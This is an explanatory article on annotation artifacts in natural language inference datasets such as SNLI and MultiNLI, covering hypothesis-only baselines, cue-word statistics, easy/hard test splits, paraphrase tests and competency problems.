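# Dataset artifacts in natural language inference: why models succeed on part of the input, and what paraphrase tests show

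## Inference benchmarks, partial-input models and paraphrase tests

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. A system takes the premise as true and picks one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction means it is definitely false, and neutral means the premise does not settle the question. Annotators still work from nearly these definitions, for instance in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people differ when they label such pairs. Some versions of the task have only two labels, entailment and everything else.

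Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give a typical example from SNLI, the Stanford NLI corpus, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock", since the woman and two men make three. A second hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", is neutral because the premise gives no motive. The third, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", counts as a contradiction because NLI labels record what an ordinary reader would conclude, even though strictly she could be selling sticks without having sold any yet.

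Natural language inference became popular as a test of language understanding because a system has to handle quantity, tense, belief and ambiguity but only has to output a single label. The score therefore doesn't also depend on a second skill, such as writing a fluent answer. This makes high accuracy look like good evidence that a system has understood the sentences, and most research on artifacts examines whether it is.

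### The making of SNLI and MultiNLI

Before 2015, the main hand-labelled entailment datasets had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. To build a larger one, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, paid about 2,500 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph but not the photograph. Using the caption and general knowledge, the worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption was the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis labelled with the category it was written for. Writing one hypothesis per label for each premise kept the labels balanced, and the finished corpus had 570,152 pairs.

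The photographs solved the problem of deciding whether two sentences refer to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. A reader can usually assume this when both sentences describe one photo.

For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers chose a label. Any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the author's own, became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. About 2 percent of these pairs got no gold label. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement was weakest on neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) suggests that this is because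 neutral covers both pairs on unrelated topics and pairs in which the hypothesis merely adds a detail to the premise.

Captions are short and describe visible scenes, so SNLI has little about time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built MultiNLI to fill that gap, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Much as with SNLI, one of 387 workers wrote three sentences for each premise, one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. Half of the test items come from those five (the "matched" half) and the rest from the other five ("mismatched"). MultiNLI is still in use, and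 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran eight large language models on it in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*.

In both corpora, the writer knew the label before writing the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, call such datasets elicited, as distinct from judged datasets, in which a program pairs sentences and people then label the pairs, and recast datasets, which a program converts from data for another task. Elicitation is quick and gives balanced labels, but the workers' writing habits also affect the hypotheses. If workers rushing to write a false sentence tend to use the same few words, those words become associated with the contradiction label.

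### Why the hypothesis alone should not be enough

The SNLI hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" is entailed by a premise about a soccer match between men. It is neutral if the premise says only that some men are standing in a park, and a contradiction if the premise says that the only men in the picture are asleep on a train. Because the label depends on both sentences, someone who reads only the hypothesis should have to guess.

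A reader can sometimes accept a hypothesis without seeing its premise. For example, one dataset made from school science questions contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". Poliak and colleagues allow that using such world knowledge may be a fair part of understanding language, even if it isn't in the spirit of the task, but they object to using statistical quirks of the particular dataset.

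To tell whether a system does better than guessing, we can compare its accuracy with two baselines. Chance accuracy is 1/k for k equally likely labels, or 33.3 percent for three. The majority-class baseline is the score of a system that gives every item the most frequent label. The two baselines are close on the three-label tests because the labels are almost balanced. Williams and colleagues give majority baselines of 34.3 percent for SNLI, 36.5 percent for matched MultiNLI and 35.6 percent for mismatched MultiNLI. The baselines differ more when the labels are uneven. If SNLI's neutral and contradiction labels are merged into a single "not entailed" label, chance is 50 percent, but a system that always answers "not entailed" scores 66 percent.

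A partial-input model turns this reasoning into a test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the recipe:

1. Choose which part of each item to keep.
2. Cut every training item and every test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut training items.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cut test items.

In NLI, a partial-input model is nearly always given only the hypothesis, which makes it a hypothesis-only model. A full-input model is trained and tested on the whole item. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) call the part that the partial-input model gets the target, and the part withheld the context. These more general terms also fit tasks with more than two sentences. In defeasible NLI, for example, a third sentence, the update,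 makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The update is the target, and the premise and hypothesis together are the context.

If a hypothesis-only model clearly beats the majority baseline, as such models do on SNLI and MultiNLI, something in the hypotheses predicts the labels. This check has become fairly routine. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a hypothesis-only test and compares the result with the 33.3 percent expected from random guessing.

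A low score from a hypothesis-only model is much weaker evidence about a dataset than a high score. To show why, Feng and colleagues built an absurd version of SNLI. They made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis now occurs equally often with every label, so a hypothesis-only model can't beat chance. A full-input model can get everything right by reading the label off the premise, without any inference. The low score rules out only patterns that the hypothesis-only model could find in the hypotheses.

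### A cue, a model that relies on it, and a change of wording

An artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from the way people made it and that predicts the label without the intended reasoning. The cue is the concrete feature that carries the pattern, such as the word "nobody" or an unusually short hypothesis. Reading items one at a time won't reveal an artifact, because it exists only in how often a cue occurs with each label across the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact doesn't make any single item wrong.

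Illegitimate cues are hard to define because a learning algorithm is supposed to use whatever predicts the label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) draws on the study of causes to define a feature as spurious if changing it would not change which label applies. Sentence length fits this definition well, because padding a hypothesis with harmless words doesn't change its label. The word "nobody" fits less well, because deleting it changes the sentence's meaning. The problem with "nobody" is that it predicts the label even without the premise.

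A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In their example, the training pictures always show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A rule that uses only position then scores as well as one that uses shape, both on these pictures and on any test pictures made the same way. Only pictures with the shapes in new places can show which of the two rules a model has learned. Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which is in the data, from the rule that a model learns.

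NLI requires the same care, since people often treat three separate claims as one. Suppose 90 of every 100 hypotheses containing "nobody" in a dataset are contradictions, and one item has the premise "Two men are sitting on a bench" and the hypothesis "Nobody is sitting on the bench."

That the dataset contains a cue is a matter of counting. No full-input model comes into it.

Researchers can test whether a particular full-input model relies on the cue by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise to "An empty bench stands under a tree." The correct answer is now entailment, but a model that relies on "nobody" will still answer contradiction.

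Sensitivity to wording is a different property of the model. If the premise about the two men stays the same and the hypothesis is reworded as "The bench is unoccupied," the pair is still a contradiction, but a sensitive model may change its answer.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, a model may train on the lopsided dataset, which contains the cue, and still learn to compare the sentences instead of using the cue. It would then label both the "empty" bench example and the "unoccupied" bench example correctly.

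A model that has learned to treat every negation as a contradiction will still apply that rule to a second dataset whose writers used negation equally often under all three labels. Its answers may also stay the same under paraphrase. If a hypothesis containing a negation is reworded as "There is no one on the bench", the model finds another negation and answers contradiction again, which is correct but based only on the negation.

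Finally, a model may use both sentences and have no rule about negation, yet handle the word "unoccupied" badly and answer neutral. This error comes from a gap in vocabulary and can occur even on a dataset without artifacts.

The most important distinction in practice is between a dataset containing a cue and a model relying on it. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in the survey *Beyond Leaderboards*, write that above-chance scores on partial input suggest that models learn to exploit the correlations. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object that a hypothesis-only model is a different model from one trained on both sentences. It learns only from hypotheses, so its success shows that they contain cues to the label, but not whether a model given both sentences would rely on those cues. Srikanth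 and Rudinger make the same point with an imagined human pupil, who has to cheat to get the answers without the relevant context but may well learn to do the task properly when given it.

This objection seems right, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which concerns AI systems that judge other systems' errors, repeats it. Giving a trained full-input model the hypothesis without its premise doesn't solve the problem either, because the model's training included no items with missing premises. If it gives the same answer as before, Elazar and colleagues note, that could be because it ignores premises or just because the input is unfamiliar.

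### Paraphrase as a test

A benchmark usually has one phrasing of each problem, a limitation that *The Wording Effect* (2026) raises about language-model benchmarks in general. A correct answer shows that the model can handle that phrasing. In a paraphrase test, the tester rewords part of the item without changing the correct label and checks whether the model's answer stays the same.

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about the cost of security at a G8 summit. The original hypothesis is that the cost will probably exceed $150 million. The paraphrase moves the summit to the front of the sentence and replaces "probably" with "likely". These changes don't affect the answer, so a model that understood the original should give the same answer for the paraphrase.

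In a paraphrase test, the correct label has to stay the same, and someone needs to check that it has, because a slight shift in meaning can change what follows from a premise. The paraphrase doesn't always have to mean exactly the same thing as the original, though. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, use label-preserving paraphrases, which keep the correct label and fit the same situation but may differ a little in meaning.

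Accuracy is a poor way to score a paraphrase test. If rewording 100 items turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the predictions have changed. For this reason, Verma and colleagues count changed predictions. Srikanth and colleagues ask how likely it is that a model's answer would still be marked the same way if the writer had phrased the item differently. They compare this to giving a child a word problem whose solution is 7 + 7. A wrong answer might mean that the child can't add or didn't follow the story, and telling the story another way helps to find out which.

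A label-flipping edit, unlike a paraphrase, changes the correct label, and the person making it alters as little of the item as possible. Kaushik and colleagues collected such edits for SNLI, and Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, collected them for ten other datasets. A model that relies only on the word "nobody" can pass a paraphrase test if the negation survives the rewording, but it fails when someone edits the premise so that the bench is empty.

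## Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone in SNLI and MultiNLI

In 2016 three Stanford students, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman, came across the artifacts in SNLI during a course project, which they reported in *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*. They were trying to label SNLI pairs more accurately by giving a classifier the original photograph as well as the sentences. As a check, they also trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, expecting about 33 percent accuracy. A linear classifier reached 62.1 percent and a small neural network 64.6 percent. A classifier trained only on premises stayed at 33 percent, as one would expect, because each SNLI premise comes with a hypothesis for every label.

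The students knew of a suggestion that many SNLI contradictions simply negate the premise. But both of their hypothesis-only classifiers did best on entailment, so negation couldn't be the whole explanation. *Natural Language Inference*, Potts's slides for the same course, credits Keselman with the observation.

Three groups independently published the same finding in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) used Naive Bayes, a simpler method that multiplies the probabilities of each word given a label. Poliak and colleagues took InferSent, a neural network that did well on SNLI at the time, and removed the part that processes the premise.

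| Model trained on hypotheses alone | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Linear classifier (Sitzmann and colleagues) | 62.1% | – | – |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3% | – | – |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| InferSent encoder (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

Naive Bayes ignores word order but still comes within six points of the neural network on SNLI, so most of the information that reveals the label must be in the individual words. Scores are lower on MultiNLI, and Poliak and colleagues suggest that the dataset's mix of genres may have weakened the artifacts. The models still beat the baseline there by 17 to 20 points.

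### Which words and lengths go with which label

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log ( p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) )

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were independent. PMI is zero when the two are equal and positive when the word appears with the label more often than independence predicts. PMI can also be calculated by dividing the label's share of the word's occurrences by the label's share of the whole dataset and taking the logarithm.

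Raw PMI favours very rare words. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word occurs 3,000 times, 2,400 of them in contradictions and 300 under each of the other labels. Its PMI with contradiction is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.333), or 1.26. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, gets 1.58, though three occurrences could easily be luck. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this with add-100 smoothing, which raises every count by 100 before the calculation. The common word then has a count of 2,500 out of 3,300 in contradictions and a PMI of 1.18. The rare word has 103 out of 303, and its PMI falls to 0.03.

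These are some of the words that came out strongest:

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | some, yes, something, sometimes, various |
| Neutral | tall, first, sad, favorite | because, popular, many, most |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat | never, no, nothing |

Poliak and colleagues used a more direct measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". "Tall" appeared in neutral examples 93 percent of the time, and "instrument" appeared in entailments 90 percent of the time. Words this infrequent can appear mostly under one label by chance, so later researchers added a statistical test.

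No single word accounts for much of the 67 percent. Of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI, none occurs in more than 3.2 percent of the contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the workers had many different habits, each of which left a weak cue to the label. A classifier does well by combining these cues.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. If length were unrelated to the label, each share would be a third. Length predicts the label less well in MultiNLI.

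### How the writing task produces the cues

The premise quoted earlier, about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, shows where these words come from. A worker who has to write something definitely true can do so by claiming less than the caption does. "There are at least three people on a loading dock" leaves out the sticks, the selling and everyone's sex. Workers who generalise like this replace "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Others just delete words, which helps to explain why entailed hypotheses are short. In 8.8 percent of SNLI entailments, every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of neutral and contradictory hypotheses.

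For a neutral hypothesis, the worker needs a sentence that fits the caption but doesn't follow from it. The obvious method is to add a detail, such as that the woman is selling sticks "to help provide for her family". Workers can add a purpose or cause, which brings in words like "because", or more easily an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", and both make the sentence longer.

An easy way to write a false hypothesis is to deny part of the caption. One SNLI worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Another, whose premise described an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge, wrote "Nobody wears a cap."

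Workers can contradict a caption without using a negation. Flickr photographs mostly show people doing things, so a worker can contradict almost any caption by writing that the person is asleep. Three of the ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list are "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". "Cat" is probably on the list because many of the photographs show dogs. One worker changed "Three dogs racing on racetrack" into "Three cats race on a track."

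The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with three example answers. The entailment was "There are animals outdoors", which generalises the dogs, drops their number and uses two of the top five entailment words, "animal" and "outdoors". The neutral example added a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers, which seems likely, although nobody collected a comparison set with a different example. Priming can't explain the negations, since the example contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", doesn't contain one.

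Negation is hard to classify as an artifact because it is a natural way to contradict someone. Potts accepts this but still counts it as one, because a dataset could pair negation with the other labels and people would have no trouble with it. For example, "Nobody is on the street" follows from "The street is deserted".

If the cues come from the writing task, hypotheses made in another way should have different cues. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) supports this with hypotheses converted from questions and answers about films. The words most typical of the non-entailed hypotheses included no negations, and length had little or no connection with the label. The cues also vary with subject. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) finds habits specific to each label in a clinical dataset too, such as repeating the premise with a negation or adding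 words that suggest good health, but length doesn't separate the labels.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much the artifacts had inflated the scores of models that see both the premise and the hypothesis. They split the test items into an easy set, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard set, which it had labeled incorrectly. The SNLI hard set has 3,261 of the 9,824 test items. They trained three of the best systems of the time on the unfiltered training data: the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

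| Model | Test set | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | SNLI | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| DAM | MultiNLI matched | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | MultiNLI matched | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | MultiNLI matched | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| DAM | MultiNLI mismatched | 72.1% | 85.7% | 56.2% |
| ESIM | MultiNLI mismatched | 73.1% | 85.2% | 58.9% |
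| DIIN | MultiNLI mismatched | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

These accuracies are now of historical interest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who also apply an easy/hard split to large language models, report 87.8 percent accuracy on matched MultiNLI for RoBERTa-base, a small pre-trained model fine-tuned on the task. OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, reaches 89.3 percent when prompted without fine-tuning.

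The 2018 models did much worse on the hard items. DIIN was wrong on 6.6 percent of the easy SNLI items and 27.3 percent of the hard ones, about four times as often. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". They also attributed most of the models' success to the easy items, but this argument is weaker than it sounds because two thirds of the SNLI items are easy. A model that was equally good at both kinds would still get two thirds of its right answers from the easy items. For DIIN, the figure is about 72 percent.

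A model that always gave fastText's answers would get every easy item right and every hard item wrong. DIIN got 72.7 percent of the hard SNLI items right, which it could hardly have done without making heavy use of the premises. So the full-input models were not using the hypothesis alone, though they may still have relied on the cues when the premise was difficult to use.

Tsuchiya made the same kind of split with Naive Bayes and found a similar drop in accuracy for two LSTMs (neural networks that process a sentence word by word). The one that processed the premise and hypothesis separately fell from 87.8 percent on easy items to 57.8 percent on hard ones. The other, which carried its memory of the premise into the hypothesis, fell from 90.1 to 65.6 percent.

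Tsuchiya also took the two trained networks and replaced every word of the premises with an "unknown word" symbol. A network that relied on the premise should have dropped to about chance. On the hard items both networks did, scoring 33.7 and 34.7 percent. On the easy items they still scored 66.0 and 56.7 percent. Tsuchiya concluded that on those items the networks were just predicting labels from the hypotheses, not doing inference.

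That conclusion goes too far. The networks scored 22 and 33 points lower on the easy items when the premises were blanked, so the premises had contributed to their performance. The blanked premises were also unfamiliar input, which makes the answers hard to interpret, as with the missing premises discussed earlier. The experiment does show that both networks had learned some of the cues in the hypotheses, because they still scored above chance with nothing else to use.

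### Other reasons why hard items may be hard

The easy/hard gap is difficult to interpret because fastText did not sort the items at random. An item whose hypothesis is typical of its label may also be a simple inference. For example, "There are animals outdoors" is easy to guess as an entailment, but it is also easy to infer from a premise about two dogs in a field. A model that ignored cues in the hypothesis would still do well on items like this and worse on unusual ones.

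Doubtful labels could have the same effect. If a worker's neutral-sounding sentence has an entailment label, fastText will probably get it "wrong", and so will a model that understands both sentences perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that human labellers often disagree on items that are hard for models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studies AFLite, a procedure that repeatedly removes the items a model predicts most easily. In both SNLI and MultiNLI, labellers had agreed less often on the items that survived, and agreement was lower when a stronger model did the filtering. Agreement was very high on the items removed in the first round. It was unclear whether the surviving items were truly difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

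In *MERGE* (2025), all the tested models failed on the same 30 items from SNLI and MultiNLI, and human labels varied widely on 66 percent of them. One premise describes a man and a lady signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, but the premise doesn't say the book is their latest, or even that they wrote it.

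Neither result is about items selected by a hypothesis-only model, so they only make the explanation plausible for the 2018 hard sets. A direct check on SNLI's hard set supports the explanation less. In *Grounded Textual Entailment*, Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) re-examined a random sample of 527 SNLI test pairs, 176 of them hard. They judged the official label wrong for 7 percent of entailments, 16 percent of contradictions and 2 percent of neutral pairs in the whole sample, compared with 6, 10 and 1 percent among the hard pairs. Outright labelling errors were therefore, if anything, slightly rarer among the hard pairs.

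Vu and colleagues also compared the language of the hard items with that of the full test set. Hard items contain antonyms slightly more often (10 percent against 9) and pronouns slightly less often (30 percent against 33), while negation is at 2 percent in both. These differences seem too small to explain a 20-point drop in accuracy, though a list of surface features could easily miss what makes an inference difficult. Reliance on cues probably accounts for part of the drop, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

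Gururangan and colleagues tried removing the easy items and training on the rest, but their first experiments were discouraging. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves only entailments and neutral items with that word, so "no" becomes a cue for those labels instead. Filtering also discards useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. They thought it might be better to balance the cues across the labels, or to run a baseline model during data collection and flag hypotheses that use an overused strategy.

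### Ten datasets made in different ways

To test for the same weakness elsewhere, Poliak and colleagues also ran their hypothesis-only model on eight datasets that, unlike SNLI and MultiNLI, were not elicited. Five are judged, meaning that people only labelled ready-made pairs, and three are recast from other tasks.

| Dataset | Method | Pairs | Hypothesis-only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
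| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.4% |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
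| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. It gained 20 and 35 points on the elicited datasets, but no more than 7 on any judged dataset. This fits the idea that asking people to write hypotheses for a given label creates artifacts. The individual words fit it too, since the most common telltale words in MPE, whose hypotheses are simplified photo captions, favour one label by much less than those in SNLI do.

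SPR is the exception, with a gain of 21 points even though no person wrote its hypotheses. The hypothesis-only model also beat the best published full-input result, 80.6 percent. SPR's hypotheses state properties of the people and things in a sentence, such as sentience. The model correctly accepted that some experts were sentient and rejected the same claim about a campaign. This is world knowledge rather than a quirk of the dataset, as in the chromosome example, but such items are still a poor test of whether a model can draw inferences from a premise.

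In FN+, the cue was bad grammar. Its hypotheses are copies of the premise with a word replaced, and a bad replacement often makes the sentence ungrammatical, as when "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand and found that 88 percent of those the model correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20 percent of those it correctly called not entailed.

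Differences in dataset size weaken the comparison between methods. As the table shows, the four datasets on which the model gained nothing are also the four smallest, with at most 10,000 pairs each, while SNLI and MultiNLI are by far the largest. A neural network trained on a few thousand hypotheses may miss cues that are there. Poliak and colleagues were also cautious and saw no general trend by method of construction.

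Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI with SICK has the same problem, although it is better controlled in other respects. Both datasets draw on the same collection of photo captions, and their sentences are similar in length and vocabulary, but SICK's sentences were made by applying hand-made rules to existing sentences. Naive Bayes beat the baseline by 29 points on SNLI but did not beat it on SICK. Tsuchiya suggests that the method of composition may be the cause, but SICK has only 4,500 training pairs against SNLI's 549,367. On SICK, Naive Bayes labeled 4,919 of the 4,927 test items neutral, the most common label, and never predicted contradiction. Training it on 4,500 SNLI pairs would have shown how much of the difference was due to training set size.

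### Lay and expert writers

Elicitation doesn't have to produce cues as strong as SNLI's. Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) collected Indonesian hypotheses for *IndoNLI* from two groups of writers under much the same protocol. The lay writers were 27 computer science students. The experts were five of the paper's authors, each with at least seven years of experience in language processing, and they were also asked to spread their items across a range of linguistic phenomena, such as numerical reasoning, idioms and word order.

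The best hypothesis-only model scored 59.8 percent on the lay test items and 46.0 percent on the expert ones, against majority baselines of 36.7 and 34.9 percent. Its lead over the baseline was about half as large on the expert items. But the training data were all lay-written, and Mahendra and colleagues point out that the experts may have had habits of their own that the model could not have learned from that data.

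Word counts avoid this objection because they need no trained model. The clearest example is the negation "tidak". In the lay data, 2,319 of the 2,905 hypotheses containing it (80 percent) are contradictions, compared with 205 of 329 (62 percent) in the expert data, so the experts had a weaker version of the same habit. People scored 89.1 percent on the expert items and 85.1 percent on the lay items, so the expert items weren't simply more confusing for people.

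## Why single words come to predict labels

The lay and expert writers of IndoNLI both tended to put "tidak" into contradictions, though to different degrees. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) show mathematically how habits like this produce correlations between words and labels. They argue that a good dataset should contain none of these correlations.

### Competency problems

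A competency problem is a task in which no simple feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. If x is a feature such as the presence of the word "cat", then p(y | x) must be the same for every label y, so 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. Combinations of features must determine the label, because otherwise the task would be impossible. The name refers to competence in linguistics, a speaker's ability to understand almost any well-formed sentence of their language.

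Gardner and colleagues argue that all tests of language understanding should be competency problems. Their main example is judging whether a film review is positive. Most reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but English speakers also understand reviews that negate the word or use it sarcastically. In their view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way, so a system that relies on it has learned about reviewers rather than about how words combine into meanings. They therefore count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, however natural it looks. They admit that deciding which features count as "simple" is somewhat arbitrary, and they mostly use single words.

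The assumption is easier to accept for NLI than for film reviews, because an NLI label describes a relation between two sentences.

### From a habit to a correlation

Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer with a procedure called rejection sampling, here for a task with two labels:

1. The writer draws an item from an unbiased pool, in which each word is equally common under both labels.
2. If the item contains a certain word but has the label that the writer doesn't associate with it, the writer throws the item away with probability r and draws again.
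3. Otherwise the item goes into the dataset.

Suppose the writer draws 200 items containing the word, 100 with each label. All 100 with the favoured label survive, but only 100 × (1 − r) of the others do. The favoured label's share of the word's occurrences is then

100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no bias, the share is 50 percent. It rises to 52.6 percent if the writer rejects one in ten unfavoured items, and to 66.7 percent if the writer rejects half. With three labels and the same rejection rate for both unfavoured ones, the formula becomes 1 / (3 − 2r), so rejecting one in ten raises the share from 33.3 to 35.7 percent. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of what biased writing produces, not of how writers think.

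The size of the dataset doesn't appear in either formula, so collecting more data in the same way won't dilute the skew, only reduce the random variation that hides it. In an unbiased two-label dataset, the share for a word that occurs 100 times has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so 52.6 percent could easily be chance. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the standard deviation is half a point, and 52.6 percent is more than five standard deviations from an even split. This is why larger datasets show more artifacts even if their writers are no more biased.

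Hiring more writers helps somewhat, because their individual quirks may cancel out, but it doesn't remove habits they share, whether from the language or from the instructions. SNLI's workers all wrote for the same task, so the dataset's size and many writers gave little protection against shared habits.

### Testing whether a word is skewed

To decide whether a word's skew is more than luck, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

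z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that fall under a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. The result is the number of standard deviations between the observed share and the expected one.

For example, a word might occur in 900 hypotheses, 450 of them contradictions. With three balanced labels, p₀ is 1/3, so we would expect about 300 contradictions. The observed share is 0.5, which is 0.167 above p₀. Dividing that difference by the denominator, √(0.222 / 900) or 0.0157, gives a z of about 10.6. If the word had occurred in only 36 hypotheses, 18 of them contradictions, the share would be the same but z would be 2.1.

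A z of 2.1 would be mildly suspicious for one word chosen in advance, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and hundreds of them would reach that level by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this by dividing their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, so a word needs a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this only if around 57 percent of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36 percent.

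In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues scored words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label. Because SNLI's labels are balanced, a word's score for a label depends, before smoothing, only on the share of the word's occurrences that carry that label. The scores therefore pick out words that appear mostly with one label and miss common words that favor a label only slightly.

### What the test finds in SNLI

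Very many of SNLI's words are above the significance threshold, far more than one would expect from a PMI ranking. The word with the highest z for entailment is "there", and the top two for neutral are "for" and "to", probably because writers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose. Someone reading through the data would be unlikely to suspect such ordinary words.

The familiar cues also appear in the hypotheses, where "nobody" has a z of 68, "sleeping" 93 and "outside" 102, according to *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022). "Sleeping" is less strongly tied to one label than "nobody" but scores higher because it is more common.

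A high z is strong evidence that a skew exists, but the skew can be tiny. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, lists the phrase "man is", which occurs 56,721 times in SNLI, 36 percent of them in contradictions. This gives a z of about 13, higher than in the worked example, but guessing "contradiction" at every "man is" would beat chance by less than three percentage points. Román Jaimes treats such phrases as noise and ranks cues by a score that gives frequency less weight.

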